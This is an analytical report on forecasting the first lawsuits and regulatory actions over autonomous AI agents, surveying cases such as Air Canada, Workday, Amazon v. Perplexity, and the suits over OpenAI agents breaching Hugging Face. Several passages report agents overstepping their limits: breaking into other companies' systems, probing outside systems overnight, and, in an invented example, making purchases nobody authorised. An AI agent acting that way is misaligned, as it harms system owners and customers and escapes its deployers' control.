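# Forecasting the first enforcement actions and liability cases involving autonomous AI agents

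## What is being forecast, and what counts as first

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, browsing the web or buying things, with little human direction at each step. Companies began selling agents before courts or regulators had settled who is legally responsible for the damage they cause. Forecasting the first enforcement actions and liability cases means assigning dates and probabilities to events such as the first lawsuit or fine over an agent's conduct.

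Some of those dates have already passed. In autumn 2026 a nonprofit and then the State of California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other dates are still open. As of 6 December 2026, there is no confirmed fine on a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) for what its agent did, and no confirmed ruling in a contested case about a frontier lab's agent. The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about break-ins by their agents. It was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

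### Agents, companies and authorities

Some legal writers define an agent more broadly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that uses AI to pick and carry out actions "without a human approving each action", including drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. By that definition the first cases are years old, because people were suing over self-driving cars well before anyone sold an agent that browses the web. The broad definition is valid, but using it would change what is being forecast. Self-driving cars are more useful here as a comparison, to see how long the law took last time.

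The developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer uses it for itself or its customers. One company can be both. The nonprofit suing OpenAI calls it "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm" in its complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). When the developer and deployer are separate companies, different rules may apply to them, so the first fine on a deployer could come years before the first fine on a developer, or after it.

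An enforcement action is any step a public authority takes against a company or person for breaking a rule, from opening formal proceedings to imposing a penalty. A liability case is a claim, brought by anyone before a court or tribunal, that someone is legally responsible for harm. California's suit is both.

Officials use these words more loosely. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by saying, "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules, and sent requests for information". *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) takes the quotation from Euronews. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In Virkkunen's usage, enforcement had begun by October, but if enforcement needs formal proceedings,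 it had not begun by 6 December. In October, people who had bet for or against "EU enforcement against OpenAI in 2026" could therefore both claim to be right.

### The stages, in an invented case

A legal matter moves through stages, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Agents that make purchases are already on the market, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of who is legally responsible for harm to consumers as wide open. Suppose a developer called Alder builds a purchasing agent, and a supermarket chain called Brook deploys it to keep customers' kitchens stocked. On 1 March 2027, the agent finds a rumour of a bad coffee harvest, infers that prices will rise, and orders thirty kilos of coffee for each of 4,000 customers, charging their cards. No customer asked for the coffee, and nobody at Brook or Alder approved the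 orders.

In May a consumer authority sends both companies an information request for the agent's logs and spending limits. The request is not an accusation, and a matter can end there. In July some of the customers start a liability case by filing a complaint in court. In November the authority, unhappy with the companies' answers, opens formal proceedings, which count as the first enforcement action.

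In April 2028 Alder accepts a consent order, a settlement that binds a company to stated conduct, usually without any admission of fault. The order requires Alder's agent to ask before it spends more than €50. Brook contests the case, and in January 2029 the authority fines it €2 million. Brook challenges the fine in court and pleads the autonomy defence, the argument that a company is not responsible because the AI acted by itself. (According to Bot Mutiny, a California statute has barred defendants since January 2026 from using that argument when they are sued over harm from AI they developed, modified or used.) In March 2030 the court rules against Brook, and this ruling is a contested judgment. Brook appeals, and the appeal court rules in September 2031.

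| Event a forecast might name | Date in the invented case | Months after the coffee order |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | May 2027 | 2 |
| Customers' complaint in court | July 2027 | 4 |
| Formal proceedings | November 2027 | 8 |
| Settlement (consent order) | April 2028 | 13 |
| Penalty | January 2029 | 22 |
| Contested judgment | March 2030 | 36 |
| Appeal ruling | September 2031 | 54 |

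All seven rows come from one incident, and a forecaster could call any of them the first case of its kind. A forecast of "the first case over a purchasing agent" that doesn't name a row can be off by up to four years, even if the forecaster is right about how events unfold.

Real matters don't always follow this order. In the United States, an agency or attorney general often has to sue before it can collect a penalty, so the penalty comes as part of a judgment or settlement. European data-protection authorities impose the fine themselves, and any court challenge comes afterwards. A settlement can also end a matter before it reaches the later stages. If Brook refunds its customers in 2028 and they drop their suit, the coffee order never produces a contested liability judgment. A forecast of a late stage therefore has to estimate both how likely the parties are to reach it and how long that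 would take.

The invented dates aren't slow by the standards of European privacy law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the dating app Tinder in January 2020 and announced a fine of €11 million on 13 November 2026, almost seven years later. The Data Protection Commission (2026) also took four years, from May 2022 to May 2026, to get from the first reports of data breaches at the bank Permanent TSB to announcing a final decision. Appeals add more time. Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* notes that in August 2026 Meta was still appealing a €1.2 billion fine that Ireland had imposed in 2023. These are data-protection cases, some of them against very large companies that operate across borders, and they probably mark the slow end of the range. The European Commission could be quicker, because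 it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models itself, without having to coordinate national regulators.

### Three choices that move the date

Which case counts as first depends partly on how autonomous a system must be to count as an agent. If Brook's software had only reordered coffee whenever a jar ran low, it would have been a fixed rule and not an agent. The largest real case near this boundary is Uber's. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and automatically deactivated a driver's account when they flagged suspected fraud or a low rating. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000. Uber disputes the decision and points to human reviews in its policies. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor,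 *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026), classes the software as an AI system making significant decisions. But the software matched a flag to a response and didn't work towards a goal through steps of its own choosing, which is what makes agents hard for the law. The fine is therefore a first penalty only if automated decision systems count as agents, and it is weak evidence of how regulators will treat systems that choose their own steps.

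Judgments raise the same problem. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Heaton 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google had argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court disagreed and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). This is already a contested ruling against a frontier lab over its AI, but the AI only generated text and took no action.

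The second choice is which stage counts, and even a named stage can have several dates. Reuters saw a copy of the Dutch authority's decision against Uber dated 17 August 2026, while PPC Land reports that the decision was published on 21 August. The French data-protection authority, which received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, posted its own notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), on 24 August. A question that closed on 20 August would have two defensible answers, depending on whether it counted the date on the decision or the date of publication. Traders on prediction markets do argue over such wording.

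The third choice is whether the case must concern what the agent did, or whether it's enough that the seller misdescribed it. Suppose Brook had advertised that its agent "never buys without your say-so". The authority could go after the advert alone. It would only have to compare the words with the coffee, and would never need to decide whether a company answers for a purchase that no human chose. Cases like that are easier to bring, and they tend to come first. Nair (2026), in *Five Weeks, Zero Agent Enforcement*, counts at least 13 actions in a campaign that the US Federal Trade Commission began in September 2024, every one of them about marketing claims and none about the software's own behaviour. (The site that carried the analysis uses AI writers, so the exact count deserves some caution.)

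California's suit against OpenAI concerns both conduct and statements. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. If California won only on the statements, many news outlets would report the first judgment over a rogue agent, but the ruling would not count for a forecast that requires a judgment about conduct.

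### Three lags

Past technologies can help with dates only if everyone measures the delay from the same starting point. There are three sensible ones.

The adoption lag is the time from a technology's first commercial use to the first legal action over it. If the first purchasing agents went on sale in July 2025 and the coffee customers were the first to sue over one, the adoption lag is 24 months. The start date is often unclear, since a pilot with three customers may or may not count as commercial use. A long lag can mean that regulators were slow or that nothing went wrong for a while.

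The rule lag runs from the day a rule can be enforced to the first action under it. If the authority's powers over purchasing agents took effect in January 2027, the rule lag to the November 2027 proceedings is ten months. This is usually the easiest of the three lags to measure because statutes specify dates, but a duty and the power to enforce it can start on different dates. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The rule lag is therefore measured from the later date, 2 August 2026.

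By 6 December that clock had run for 126 days without formal proceedings against either lab. This is a censored observation, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. A dataset should record it as "more than 126 days", because dropping the case would make regulators look faster than they are. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to decide in December or January. If it opens proceedings then, the lag will be between four and six months. It may not open them, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing.

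The incident lag is the time from a harmful event to the first legal action over it. It was four months for the coffee order and under three for the breach of Hugging Face, which happened in July 2026 and led to the nonprofit's suit on 29 September. Incident lags look short partly because harmful events that nobody sues over have no lag and drop out of the list. The lags are therefore a fair guide to how quickly a lawsuit follows once someone decides to sue, but they are of little use for predicting whether anyone will.

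### Checking a claimed first

Two web pages report first penalties that would overturn much of the above. Neither report holds up.

The earlier one is an April 2025 weekly news digest from AI Agent Store, a site that sells hosted agents. It reports that a German technology firm became the first company fined under the AI Act, for customer-service agents that allegedly discriminated against non-native speakers. The digest names neither the firm nor the authority that fined it, and it cites no source. Nobody could have imposed a fine under the Act in April, because under Article 113 its chapter on penalties did not apply until 2 August 2025.

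The second report, CallSphere's *AI Agents and Privacy*, is far more detailed. It is a blog post from a company that sells AI voice agents, and it describes three fines under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, supposedly announced between 3 and 14 March 2026. In its account, France fined Aethon Technologies €85 million, Ireland fined TechFlow AI €52 million, and Germany's federal commissioner fined DataMind GmbH €45 million. The post quotes officials and includes what looks like a decision number.

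The French claim is the easiest to test, because the regulator publishes a table of its sanctions. In the version dated 14 April (CNIL, 2026), the largest fine for all of March is €15,000, imposed on an event ticket seller. The table omits company names but gives the amounts, including a €325 million fine from September 2025, so an €85 million fine would be easy to spot. Later notices on CNIL's *Sanctions* page, up to 29 October, cover matters such as cookies and a hospital's data security, and Uber's fine is the closest of them to a case about an agent. In July, four months after the supposed precedent on agents, CNIL co-published an exploratory note on agentic AI and personal data, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique*.

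The evidence against the Irish fine is weaker. TechFlow AI doesn't appear on the Data Protection Commission's *Published Decisions* page, but the page is updated late. In a copy from June 2026, the first decision listed was from December 2025, although the regulator had announced the Permanent TSB decision in May. The German fine is doubtful because Germany has long left the supervision of most private companies to its state authorities, so a federal fine on an AI vendor would be odd. Since the official record contradicts the French fine, the other two shouldn't be believed until a decision turns up.

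Readers can run three simple checks on any claimed first. One is whether the authority's own notices or the court's docket show the case, and whether they would show it if it existed. Another is whether the rule was enforceable on the dates of both the supposed breach and the supposed fine. The last is what the authority objected to, because a real fine can be a false first for agents if it punished an advert or a fixed rule. The amount of detail in a report is a poor guide to its accuracy. The CallSphere post has far more detail than most accurate news reports, and language models can easily produce that sort of detail.

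## Legal routes to responsibility, and the early disputes that tested them

Claimants and regulators have so far not needed a special law to bring cases over AI agents, and have relied on statutes and court-made rules that are mostly decades old. Six of these routes matter most for agents: deceptive marketing, misstatement to a customer, discrimination, unauthorised computer access, negligence together with product liability, and contract. They differ a lot in what a claimant has to prove, and only some require intent. People tend to bring the claims they can prove, so these differences give some idea of which first cases and enforcement actions should come early.

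### Deceptive marketing

In the United States, the usual basis for enforcement is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that it mattered to the decision to buy. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive. Private parties can't sue under Section 5, but the states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can enforce.

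On 25 August 2025 the FTC announced a case against Air AI, a company that sold business coaching and a conversational system called Odin. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests that it may be the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of an AI agent. Air AI had advertised that Odin could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and replace sales staff. The alleged problem with Odin was that it did too little. According to the FTC, it often couldn't place an outbound call or take down an email address, and buyers had to script an answer to every potential question in advance. Some buyers reportedly lost as much as $250,000. The case settled in 2026. DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposed order bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and imposes an $18 million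 judgment.

The Air AI case was one of a series over "AI washing", or overstating what a product's AI can do. These cases multiplied after the FTC launched its Operation AI Comply campaign in September 2024. DLA Piper counted Air AI as the twelfth since 2024 and the fourth of 2025. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which would require at least nine more in the last four months of the year. Lawyers may be defining AI washing differently. DLA Piper's lower count fits better with Nair's total of at least 13 for the whole campaign.

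On either count, the cases concern what companies said about their products. A media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that was marketed as listening to conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the service only resold lists of email addresses. The FTC also alleged that another company, Workado, had overstated the accuracy of its detector of AI-written text.

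In one earlier case, the FTC did target what the software could be used for. In 2024 it obtained a consent order against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson dissented, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. He has since become chair, and in December 2025 the commission adopted his reasoning and set the order aside. The FTC went further in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. It took the view that wrong outputs don't necessarily breach Section 5, but that a company may deceive customers if it misstates how likely they are. A seller therefore takes a greater risk by promising that an agent "never" does something than by giving an honest error rate.

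Section 5 could still reach an agent's conduct through its ban on unfair practices. The FTC would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits, but again it wouldn't have to prove intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that Ferguson objected to the Rytr case because the law requires proof of such an injury. The present commission will probably want real victims before it acts. It also generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5 alone, and large money judgments usually rest on more specific rules, such as those on telemarketing. The first FTC action over an agent's conduct might therefore carry no fine.

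### Misstatement to a customer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares before flying to his grandmother's funeral. According to the chatbot's reply, he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. But the airline's policy required passengers to apply before flying, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. This type of claim doesn't require proof of dishonesty, and only a person who relied on the statement can bring it.

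The airline's defence made the case famous. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That wording is the tribunal's summary, and the airline may not have put it so baldly. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. It said it made no difference whether a customer got the information from a fixed page or a chatbot.

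Air Canada's attempt at the autonomy defence is the best known, and it failed about fifteen months after the chatbot conversation. The ruling is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the Munich court that held Google liable for its AI summaries in 2026, which carries much more weight than the tribunal, also rejected the argument that users could check for themselves.

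The claim was against the deployer, so nobody had to find out who had built the chatbot. A customer would have much the same claim if an agent confirmed a cancellation it never made. Such cases are cheap to bring and quick to decide, but they are small, and the first one over an agent could easily go unreported. A forecaster who waits for news coverage may record a date that is months late.

### Discrimination by a vendor

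In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act on someone else's behalf. *Mobley v. Workday* depends on that meaning, which is much older than the software industry's use of the word.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. US employment law covers employers and their agents, so he had to argue that Workday acted as an agent when it screened applicants for its customers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, accepted this legal theory and let the case go ahead. She reasoned that if the employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, it didn't matter that software did it.

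The main claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice screens out a protected group at a disproportionate rate. Plaintiffs have to identify the practice and prove the disparity. The defendant can then try to show that the practice is relevant to the job or, for age claims, that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. These claims can succeed even if nobody intended the bias, as Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* explains. Both rejected applicants and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, can sue. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief but hadn't brought a workplace-AI case of its own, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority,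 so private plaintiffs will probably have to bring these cases themselves for now.

The case has moved slowly, but it has grown. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law and a claim that its software picks up "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal published the Reuters report on that ruling as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

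Workday's best hope on the age claim may be to argue that the statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims over age. HR Dive reports that two federal appeal courts have read it that way. Lin allowed the claim anyway, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse class actions on the other grounds. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It also argued that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Applicants, it said, described the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't.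 The court will hear these arguments on 9 March 2027. More than three and a half years into the case, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's features match and rank candidates, so they aren't agents in the software sense. But the delegation argument would be stronger against software that interviewed and rejected candidates by itself, because its vendor could hardly deny that the employer had delegated the decision.

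### Unauthorised computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, dates from 1986 and is the first route here in which intent matters. To win a civil claim like Amazon's, a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information. The claimant must also show at least $5,000 in losses. The computer's owner can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same wording.

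In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that the assistant wasn't welcome in its store, but Perplexity wouldn't add the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

In March 2026 a district judge found the question close but granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) barring Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the injunction also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect.

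One of the appeal judges said the statute was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. On 4 August 2026 the court lifted the injunction because, in its view, Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so the judges didn't have to answer the question about intent.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning began with how the data moves. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The court decided that the user was accessing the store with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity was not using the assistant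 to get in. Nor could the assistant itself violate the statute, which applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person. Since the same words define a crime, the judges applied the rule that ambiguity in a criminal statute favours the defendant. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court turned down its latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, so it didn't end the lawsuit.

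The ruling gives developers less protection than the headlines suggested. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out that a footnote also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. An earlier case shows that this is a real threat. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

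The outcome also depended on how Perplexity had built the product. If an agent runs on its developer's own servers and connects directly to another company's systems, with no customer operating it, the developer can't easily argue that someone else accessed them. Intent would then become the main issue.

### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is the general law of carelessness. According to a California Legislature analysis, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of an injury that led to damages. The "proximate" requirement excludes harm too remote from the breach. Anyone owed the duty can sue, and the defendant's intent is irrelevant.

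Breach is the hard element to prove in a negligence claim involving an AI agent. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable company in the same position, and there isn't much settled practice yet on how long to test an agent or when to make it ask a human. The first judges will have to work this out from competing expert witnesses, which takes time. US courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and those are mostly the losses a purchasing agent can cause.

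Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for a defect even if it was careful, but American courts haven't decided whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so that case won't resolve the question. The suits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may become the first serious tests of liability for an agent's unsafe design.

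The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so nobody could have brought a claim under it as of 6 December. An agent already on sale stays under the old rules unless a later update or its own continued learning changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

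Under the directive a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release. Because the company usually has all the evidence, a court can order it to disclose what it holds once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technical for a claimant to prove. The company can still avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Lawyers will dispute this defence in cases about unpredictable systems, although member states may remove it.

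The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or the losses of a business, which is a large gap for forecasting purposes. The customers in the invented coffee case lost only money, so they would get nothing under the directive, and neither would a company whose servers an agent broke into. But someone could have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs while tidying their laptop, so the first case under the directive may look more like that than like a cyberattack. Other claims remain under each member state's negligence law, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

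### Contracts made by software

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew of the deal or reviewed it. The act's definition of such a program, which it calls an "electronic agent", is broad enough to cover both a simple ordering script and a modern AI agent. A federal statute from 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

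Normally, only a party to the contract can sue on it. That party must prove the agreement, the breach and the loss, but not a guilty mind. If Brook, the supermarket chain in the coffee example, had let its agent order all 120 tonnes from a wholesaler, it would almost certainly have to pay, because it set the agent to work. The customers, who agreed to let an agent keep their kitchens stocked, are in a better position because they can argue that a gamble on the coffee harvest went beyond what they had authorised.

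Intent can still matter under the law of mistake, as it did in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading programs. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange let B2C2's program sell ether at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. No human had been watching, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020 the majority looked to the programmer and found that he hadn't set out to exploit such an error, so the contracts stood. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same outputs, so what the programmer had in mind was a fair guide to what it did. That would not hold for an agent that chooses its own steps, and courts will need another test.

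### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code is the clearest attempt to remove one defence to all these claims. Since January 2026, it has barred developers and deployers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. This includes chatbots, hiring software and agents, but probably not software that follows a fixed rule.

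The section bars the autonomy defence, but its main effect is to save courts from having to consider an argument that was already failing. Before the bill passed, the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how the AI behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

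A company can contest causation by showing that something else produced the harm, such as an outsider who planted false instructions on a web page that the agent read. The developer and the deployer can also blame each other, and they will probably do so often because neither can blame the agent.

Foreseeability may matter most, because a defence based on it closely resembles the barred argument. Brook cannot plead that the agent decided by itself to buy coffee, but it can try to show that a year of testing had never produced a purchase based on a rumour and that no careful company would have expected one. A court has to separate "the AI did it" from "nobody could have seen this coming", even though the evidence for both will be largely the same in a case about an agent. The foreseeability defence weakens over time because every published incident makes the next similar one easier to foresee,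 so defendants in the earliest cases have the best chance with it.

The section also doesn't relieve a plaintiff of proving state of mind where a statute requires it. If the plaintiff has to prove that a company acted knowingly, the company can answer that none of its people knew, because this denies the plaintiff's case and isn't the defence that the section bars. A California statute also can't change the elements of a federal claim, such as one under the CFAA. The section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits an injured person or company better than a state suing for civil penalties, so a defendant might contest whether it applies to the state's suit.

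Connecticut may have gone further in employment discrimination law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a state law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. The report comes from a minor news site, so it is worth checking against the statute.

### Regulators' statements, and the doubt about hacking laws

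In autumn 2026 several regulators took the same position as section 1714.46 without waiting for new laws. On 25 September FTC chair Ferguson told a Reuters event that it wasn't the time for new AI legislation and that the FTC would use the powers it had. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?", and added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied. A few days later, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

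Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in October that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). In April, a forum of the ICO and the regulators for communications, financial services and competition had sounded less certain. Its blog post described autonomous systems as blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). The four regulators issued a joint statement on the subject on 30 October.

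These statements show that the regulators expect to use existing law, and they make it harder for a company to claim later that it had no warning. They are not enforcement actions and do not bind courts.

Ferguson's comparison of an agent with a tool implies that a human or a company is responsible for what the agent does, but doesn't settle which one. The Ninth Circuit also called Perplexity's assistant a tool, with the result that the user, not the developer, was responsible for the access. The comparison is weaker still for a loss-of-control incident, in which the agent does something that nobody told it to do, outside the limits its developer or deployer set.

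Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem before a Senate subcommittee a few days after Ferguson spoke. He agreed that agents aren't independent of the companies that create them. But he argued that both the civil and the criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the CFAA requires that a person intentionally access a computer. An engineer who starts a test and goes home hasn't intended a break-in that the agents devise overnight. The agents may have pursued it deliberately, but the law can't attribute their intent to the company, as it often can with an employee's.

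A prosecutor could answer Ohm's objection by arguing that a company which had watched its agents probe outside systems before, and ran them again without better controls, knew well enough what would happen. Deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge in US criminal law. But these arguments depend on a history of such behavior, so they would work better against a company's second incident than its first. Ohm's objection looks right for the early cases, and it makes the first judgment over an agent's conduct less likely to be a hacking judgment.

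### Which claims should succeed first

The other obstacle, besides intent, is getting evidence. Logs and internal messages show what an agent did and what its developer knew, but outsiders can't see them. Some public bodies can demand these records before deciding whether to sue. A private claimant in the United States usually has to file first and survive a motion to dismiss, and may still not get enough evidence. In the Workday case, the company says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

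| Route | Must someone have intended or known? | Who can bring it | Can they demand documents before suing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair practices | No | FTC; under state law, attorneys general and often consumers | Public authorities can |
| Misstatement to a customer | No, carelessness is enough | The customer who relied on it | Rarely |
| Discrimination (disparate impact) | No | Applicants; EEOC | Only the EEOC |
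| Unauthorised computer access | Yes | The computer's owner; prosecutors | Only prosecutors |
| Negligence | No, carelessness is enough | Anyone harmed to whom the defendant owed a duty | Rarely |
| Product liability (EU) | No | Injured individuals | Rarely, but courts can order disclosure during the case |
| Contract | Not usually | The other party | Rarely |

Public bodies with the power to demand documents will probably bring the first successful legal actions over what an AI agent did, using old, general statutes that don't require proof of intent. Consumer-protection law fits best, and in Europe data-protection law is a close second.

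The prediction is about successful actions because private parties can easily file first. Private claimants brought three of the four early disputes above, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI about seven weeks before California did. But filing requires only a complaint, while a penalty or a contested judgment requires evidence. Air AI settled within about a year of the FTC's complaint. The Workday plaintiffs, who have a much larger case and had no power to investigate before they sued, are still arguing over who may take part.

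Four disputes are a small sample, and they are well known partly because they were early. Patterns are also easy to find in past lawsuits, so the prediction deserves little credit for fitting them. A criminal conviction for hacking as the first judgment over an agent would count heavily against it. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the EU's AI Act would count against only part of it. The act is new and specific to AI, but it lets the Commission demand documents and fine the provider of a general-purpose model for negligence without proving intent.

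## Algorithmic trading: how long the first penalties took

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and sends the orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind, with programs doing this in fractions of a second. Most trading programs follow fixed rules, so they aren't AI agents. But they did act by themselves and sometimes did harm, and regulators had to decide whom to punish and for what. Regulators published the dates, amounts and reasons for their penalties, which makes trading one of the better-documented precedents for AI agents.

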